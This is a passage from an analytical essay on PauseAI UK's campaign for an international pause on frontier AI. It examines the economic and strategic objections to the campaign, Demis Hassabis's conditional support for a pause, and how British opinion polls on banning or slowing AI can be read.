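Kendall also argued on economic grounds that the countries that harness AI would lead the race to cure diseases, discover new materials and create trillion-dollar companies. The government was putting £500 million into British AI firms through its Sovereign AI programme. She expected the world market for AI chips to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and calculated that a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. That share is an ambition, and Kendall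 did not estimate what a pause would cost.

Much of this could survive a pause that exempts existing and narrow models. The chip business is more at risk, because a pause would reduce demand for training hardware, and PauseAI's longer-term plan includes possible limits on better chips. Some start-ups might suffer too. Sovereign AI has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, was a key architect of DeepMind. A firm like that would have to wait if it wanted to train a frontier model.

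Miller argues that a pause would require less sacrifice from people than action on climate change does. Nobody would have to use less energy, he told Foot, because "we are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI". People would keep the tools they already have, but they would go without others they might otherwise have had, some of which could matter enormously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI would help to cure cancer and might help to eradicate tropical diseases, before adding that it carried "immense and grave risks". If only a more powerful general model can deliver those cures, exempting narrow systems from the pause would not prevent the deaths that each year of delay would cause.

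The strength of the objection depends on how much narrow systems can achieve and how likely a catastrophe is. Neither Kendall nor Miller has estimated the benefits that a pause would delay. The campaign's best argument is probably that people could still enjoy those benefits after a pause, but not after extinction.

Demis Hassabis shows that someone can expect great things from AI and still accept a delay. PauseAI reported in its invitation to the February march that he had told the journalist Emily Chang he would support a pause in principle. The interview took place at Davos on 20 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

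PauseAI's conditions are that every rival pauses too and that independent auditors monitor each company and country. The wording is the campaign's, and the invitation does not quote Hassabis, so it is unclear whether he agreed to the auditing. A company risks little by saying it would pause on these conditions, because its rivals can prevent them from ever being met.

Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* summarised a more detailed proposal that Hassabis made in July. He wants an American standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch. If major risks emerged, the leading laboratories could coordinate a "slowdown". Under this plan they would continue unless someone found a serious problem, whereas PauseAI UK wants them to stop until someone can show that their systems are safe. The campaign can cite Hassabis's support against Kendall's claim that a pause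 means retreating from progress, but that support does not amount to endorsing the treaty.

Semafor had called him DeepMind's chief executive, but by late November the Prime Minister's Office was calling him its chair. If his role has changed, he may no longer be able to commit the company to a pause.

### Talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono criticised the February march as a participant. The blogger dismissed as hype speakers' praise of AI as transformative and their suggestions of how great it could be in moderation, and found their warnings of doom often nonsensical and always remote from people's actual experience of AI. The blogger argued that "AI" is a marketing term for many different technologies, frequently put to bad uses, and a political construct that keeps old forms of power in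 place. The blogger also thought it futile to call on technology companies to embrace regulation, because the economic system rewards them for doing the opposite.

This critic named PauseAI but dismissed it "for a few reasons" without giving them. The objection about futility applies better to the march's demand for statements from company heads than to a treaty, which would bind companies even if they objected.

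The coalition replied that people did not have to choose. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer that both sides had good points and should not be "played out against each other". But she called the future scenarios "less likely but very serious", which PauseAI's leaders would probably dispute. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

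That answers whether the two groups can march together, but not the complaint that extinction warnings repeat the industry's own claims about how powerful its products are. "Slow down" is also vague enough to cover both a treaty on frontier AI and a local limit on data centres. PauseAI UK's partners may have some reason for suspicion, because its strategy treats their concerns partly as a "stepping stone" towards its own.

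Press coverage shows little sign that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Real Media barely mentioned superintelligence in its report of the February march. It gave space to Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at York, who compared the 50 gigawatts requested for 140 new British data centres with the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that month.

Government policy gives the critics more support. Burnham's four guardrails deal with control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, but don't mention artists' copyright or data centres' energy use. Ministers may be dealing with those elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence that one concern has displaced the other.

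By winter the groups were marching separately. Pull The Plug stressed the harm that AI already does to women, racialised people and trans people in its call for the December march. But Mills saw placards there reading "Stop AI before it stops us", so concerns about present harm and about AI's threat to humanity still overlap at protests.

### The campaign is too small to matter

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and friend of the campaign, which had screened his documentary in Parliament, made the most careful version of this objection. He considers Miller one of the most competent people in the field and wants PauseAI UK to keep its funding. But in June 2026 he publicly questioned the strategy set out in *One year of PauseAI UK*, especially the campaign's hope of a million-strong march that would push the prime minister into negotiating a pause.

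Trazzi first worked out where steady growth would lead. If the 300 marchers of February 2026 doubled every seven months, there would be about 10,000 by February 2029, around when one forecasting group expects AI to outperform top human experts. That is a hundredth of what the plan needs. He then estimated the chance that the whole scenario would happen, disaster included:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

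Judging by his labels, the three numbers are the chances that protests keep doubling, that a disaster serves as a warning, and that the government responds.

Miller objected that the last two probabilities are not independent, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He is right, but multiplying is still valid if the last number means the chance of a response given a disaster, which may be what Trazzi intended. Their real disagreement is about the size of that number, which Miller called "fairly high" without giving a figure. With Miller's higher estimate of 0.3 for the warning and Trazzi's other numbers, the result is 1.5 per cent. If the government also had an even chance of responding, it would be 7.5 per cent. That is 15 times Trazzi's estimate but still unlikely, and it is only the chance of opening negotiations.

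Trazzi also asked whether such a large protest might happen without PauseAI, and how much influence Britain would have over a treaty. Miller answered that London had consistently had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, though he admitted that there were "a million confounders". He said the better question for a donor was how much bigger the protests would be with funding. He did not address Britain's influence, which is arguably the weakest part of the plan.

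Miller largely conceded the objection to the seven-month doubling rate. He said he had meant that protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up, not that the figure was precise. He also said a protest in February 2025 was small because he had been busy and put less work into it. Turnout may therefore reflect the organisers' effort as much as public concern.

The November march, held almost nine months after the February one, is a first test of the claim. The implied doubling time depends on which estimates one uses. Miller considers the table's starting figure of 150 for PauseAI's share of the February march somewhat too low, because many people came for both groups.

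| February marchers | November marchers | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 7.2 months |
| 300 | 1,000 | 5.0 months |
| 150 | 700 | 3.9 months |
| 150 | 1,000 | 3.2 months |

The campaign roughly matched or beat its claim on all of these figures, and it met the goal it set in June of at least doubling the February turnout. But Coxon resigned in between, so part of the growth may be a one-off jump. Even if the growth continues, Trazzi's main point holds. If turnout started at 1,000 in November 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach about 14,500 by February 2029. If it doubled every five months, it would reach about 42,000.

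The lobbying plan needs fewer people. If the 100 or so volunteers who reliably turn up doubled in number every seven months, there would be 10,000 in just under four years. The campaign's clearest success so far, the 2025 letter to Hassabis, came when its protests drew only a few dozen people.

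## What surveys show about British support for slowing AI

In polls, about three in five British adults say they would ban AI smarter than humans, and larger majorities want companies to prove that their systems are safe. Support falls sharply when pollsters ask about stopping all new AI research or mention that China might take the lead. None of the surveys described here tested PauseAI UK's full demand, a verified international pause that leaves existing systems running, so they are only indirect evidence of support for it.

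### Who commissioned the polls

PauseAI UK seems to make little use of polling and does not appear to have commissioned a survey of its own. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the group's task as turning "loose public concern" into political pressure, which assumes that the concern already exists. The main campaign polls come from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants binding limits on the most powerful AI. ControlAI hired the polling company YouGov in October 2023 and again in January 2025.

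Other campaigners have used ControlAI's figures. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) cited the first poll in a newsletter that also advertised PauseAI's protest at Bletchley Park. A later British petition, *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits*, reports that 87 per cent of the public want proof of safety before release and that 74 per cent want the government to prevent superhuman AI from arriving soon. The 87 per cent figure matches the 2025 poll, and the 74 per cent figure apparently comes from a poll taken 15 months earlier, in 2023.

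### What ControlAI's polls found

The first poll took place two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 57 per cent supported slowing the increase in AI's capabilities and 24 per cent opposed it. Sixty per cent supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI.

The treaty question comes closest of any in these polls to PauseAI UK's demand, because it concerns an agreement between countries. The ban it describes would be stricter than a pause because it sets no condition for starting again, but more lenient because companies could keep building stronger models until those models approached human level.

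YouGov conducted the second poll online on 16 and 17 January 2025, questioning 2,344 UK adults. Perrigo's TIME article *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) reported that 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human models. In the same poll, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 73 per cent favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence" and 63 per cent wanted to prohibit AI that can repeatedly improve itself.

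The word "quick" probably explains much of the gap between 73 and 60 per cent. Someone who would welcome superintelligence in 2060 could still oppose its quick development. The 2023 poll shows the same pattern, with 74 per cent wanting public policy to stop AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities and 60 per cent wanting to prevent it outright. In both polls, roughly one person in seven seems to have wanted a delay without a permanent ban, as PauseAI UK does. The 60 per cent figure may therefore understate sympathy for the group's position.

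The 87 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Most people probably assume that a competent company could prove its systems safe, as the makers of medicines and aircraft do. If PauseAI is right that nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, the law would work much like a pause. But respondents who did not believe this could support the law without expecting it to halt AI development.

On its results page, ControlAI paraphrases the questions, which makes them harder to judge. It describes the 87 per cent as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which is much vaguer than the law in TIME's report, so a person could easily agree to one and hesitate over the other.

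### When a question names a price

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from a national survey that Public First, a British research company, ran in 2024 before the general election campaign began. Respondents could say that a policy should happen now, might be necessary later or was a bad idea. Banning new research into AI was the only policy that more people considered a bad idea (40 per cent) than wanted now (17 per cent). About half were open to a ban at some point.

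A ban on new AI research would go much further than the pause PauseAI UK proposes, because it would also cover narrow systems. Dupont and colleagues blur this difference when they describe the same list of policies as including "a pause on new research".

The same respondents supported several of the campaign's demands. Sixty-eight per cent wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety, 63 per cent wanted data centres and advanced chips to be tracked, and 70 per cent wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm. Most respondents therefore supported many of the measures that a pause would need, though few wanted to ban research.

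Public First also asked about the pace of advanced AI, and included keeping the current pace as an option. More than a third wanted to slow development down, more than a third wanted to keep the current pace, and only a small minority wanted to speed up. Only months earlier, ControlAI had found 57 per cent in favour of slowing down, apparently without offering the current pace as a choice. People who are mildly uneasy but accept the current pace will often say yes to slowing down when the only other answer is no.

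When the survey asked respondents to choose between caution and national advantage, 43% said Britain should develop AI responsibly even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead, while 39% preferred to stay at the frontier and have the world's most powerful systems. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on that four-point lead would also be about four points, so the public may have been evenly split.

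This question presents the public with the argument that rivals would gain from a slowdown, and it assumes that those rivals carry on. It therefore tests support for something like a unilateral slowdown, which PauseAI UK says it does not want. The result cannot show how people would answer if China also stopped, but it suggests that the campaign would lose a good deal of support if voters came to accept Kendall's argument.

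### What the margin of error can explain

Chance accounts for very little of the disagreement between these polls. For a result of 60 per cent among 2,344 people, the simple 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 2,344) ≈ 0.020, or 2 percentage points

Here 0.6 is the share who agreed, 0.4 is the share who did not, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. If YouGov had drawn its sample at random, the true figure would probably lie between 58 and 62 per cent. In Public First's poll, 17 per cent wanted an immediate ban on new research, which is 43 points below YouGov's 60 per cent. Even if Public First had interviewed only 1,000 people, sampling error would explain about three of those points.

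The simple formula somewhat understates the margin of error. Online pollsters recruit people who have agreed to take surveys, then weight the answers so that the sample resembles the country, which usually makes the results less precise. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* gives a margin of 2.7 points for a December 2025 survey that used YouGov's data, while the simple formula would give 1.9 points for its base of 2,774 people. That survey deliberately interviewed extra people from some groups, so weighting probably widened its margin more than it does for most polls. A realistic margin for ControlAI's poll might be two to three points, which still leaves about 40 points to explain.

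On 19 February 2026 YouGov asked 4,668 adults in Great Britain which of several views of AI's development came closest to their own. YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which of the following* (2026) shows a split of 79, 8 and 13 per cent. The large sample keeps the margin of error on the largest figure to about one point, but it does not show what people meant. Because 79 per cent support for stricter rules would be a very different finding from 79 per cent support for a halt, the figure is not evidence for a pause unless it is quoted with the answer people chose.

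### Worry, regulation and a pause

Many Britons worry about what AI will do to the economy. In 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, surveyed more than 3,700 adults with the pollster Ipsos. According to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, 38 per cent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity. The Independent put the first figure at 39 per cent and used the word "threat", which sounds broader than an economic risk.

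The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* does not recommend that anyone slow down, and it argues against pausing the government's plans for AI until attitudes improve. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, it advises ministers to test systems for safety, regulate them proportionately and run a national campaign to win people over. The pause it rejects concerns the use of AI in Britain, not the training of frontier models.

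King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which Opinium questioned a representative sample of 2,000 UK adults in April 2026. Fifty-seven per cent expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, 41 per cent were afraid of it, and 22 per cent thought it would destroy jobs quickly enough to cause civil unrest. Yet 43 per cent expected to use AI in the future, while 26 per cent did not. Workers were also less worried for themselves than for the country, with 55 per cent not worried that AI would replace their own job.

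People who fear for jobs can support remedies that don't require anyone to stop building better models. In the King's survey, 53 per cent backed government-guaranteed retraining, and 53 per cent backed a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A pause might not ease this worry, because companies could go on replacing workers with the systems they already have.

The King's researchers disagreed somewhat about what their findings meant. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and wants it done better. Bobby Duffy, who directs the King's Policy Institute, thought people's instinct was to move more carefully. The figures support Duffy a little better, because two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. They were willing to accept delay to get regulation, which is weaker than asking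 for delay.

Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, based on the December 2025 survey, concludes, much as Simperl does, that Britain "isn't asking anyone to stop". Both are interpretations, and ControlAI could cite its 60 per cent figure against them.

The direct questions about slowing, stopping or restraining AI produced very different levels of support.

| Survey | Proposal | In favour | Cost or alternative mentioned |
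|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% | None |
| King's College London, April 2026 | Regulate AI companies closely | 66% | Slower development |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Outlaw smarter-than-human AI | 60% | None |
| ControlAI, October 2023 | Ban smarter-than-human AI by treaty | 60% | None |
| ControlAI, October 2023 | Slow the increase in AI's capabilities | 57% | None |
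| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly | 43% | Countries like China may lead |
| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Slow the development of advanced AI | More than a third | Keep the current pace, or speed up |
| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Ban new AI research now | 17% | Perhaps later, or a bad idea |

Two-thirds of respondents to the King's survey supported the policy even though the question mentioned a drawback, so mentioning one does not always turn people against a policy. People may mind slower progress less than they mind a rival getting ahead. Timing could also matter, since the King's and Public First surveys were two years apart.

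Questions about regulation vary almost as much. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* found that 72 per cent supported laws on the use of AI, but only 58 per cent thought an independent regulator should ensure its safety. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* reports that 89 per cent supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. NatCen seems to have asked who should be responsible, with the government and the companies as other options, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute apparently asked only whether people liked the idea of a regulator.

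### Sponsors and the habit of agreeing

ControlAI and the Tony Blair Institute both had an interest in the answers to their polls. Sponsors influence polls through their choice of questions and headlines, so this is no reason to think that YouGov or Ipsos miscounted. Two descriptions of poll results differed in emphasis, though both fit the numbers. ControlAI called support for regulation overwhelming. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a release from an American technology think tank about what appears to be Public First's survey, stressed that people were about as keen to stay at the frontier as to develop AI responsibly.

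One reason for caution about ControlAI's 2023 poll is that respondents supported every regulation it proposed, including some technical ones. For example, 71 per cent agreed that policy should regulate the creation of AI models rather than their deployment. ControlAI took this consistent support as a sign that public opinion was firm, but people tend to agree with proposals that sound responsible, especially on subjects they have not thought about. Only 31 per cent of respondents to a Public First survey said they could confidently explain how modern AI models work. In that survey, majorities backed a long list of new rules, but 56 per cent also agreed that Britain should move cautiously before making new rules, so some respondents must have agreed with both.

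Hypothetical questions can also produce radical answers. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov finding that 42 per cent of British adults would get rid of generative AI if they could, rising to 55 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. This goes beyond anything PauseAI UK proposes. But a survey by DSIT, the government's technology department, found that 59 per cent of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. People give up nothing by telling a pollster they would get rid of a technology, and for many the answer probably expresses irritation more than support for a policy.

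### Polls since September 2026

The main polls on a ban predate Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed, so they may understate current support. More recent polling suggests that public opinion has become more negative. In mid-September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported greater concern after a week of such warnings. The same month, Ipsos (2026) found British anxiety about technology at record levels. In early October, three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

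These findings concern anxiety and trust, and do not show that more people now want a pause. Polls taken in a week of alarming headlines may also record a reaction that fades. People's use of AI seems to have changed less than their feelings about it, since YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in the autumn that half the public still used AI every week. Repeating ControlAI's treaty question would be a much better test of whether September's events changed people's minds about stopping AI.

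### How much it matters to voters

Support in a poll is weak evidence of how strongly people hold a view. In 2023, 66 per cent agreed with ControlAI that AI was an important issue for public policy, but they did not have to rank it against hospitals or rent. Public First did compare AI with climate change. Twenty-four per cent thought superintelligence had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a century, and about ten percentage points more thought the same of climate change.

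ControlAI also stresses that support for regulation crosses party lines. Such agreement may be easier while the parties have no strong reason to disagree. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 47 per cent of Britons supported a tax on work done by AI and 20 per cent opposed it. Support was between 55 and 58 per cent among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters, but 38 per cent among Conservatives and 34 per cent among Reform UK supporters. A pause could divide voters similarly once politicians started to argue about who would pay for it.

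PauseAI UK's lobbying plan depends more on committed supporters than on majority support. Sixty per cent of British adults is more than 30 million people, and the plan needs 10,000 volunteers, or about one in 3,000 of them. Asking people whether they would write to their MP about AI, or change their vote over it, would be more useful to the campaign than asking again whether they approve of a ban.
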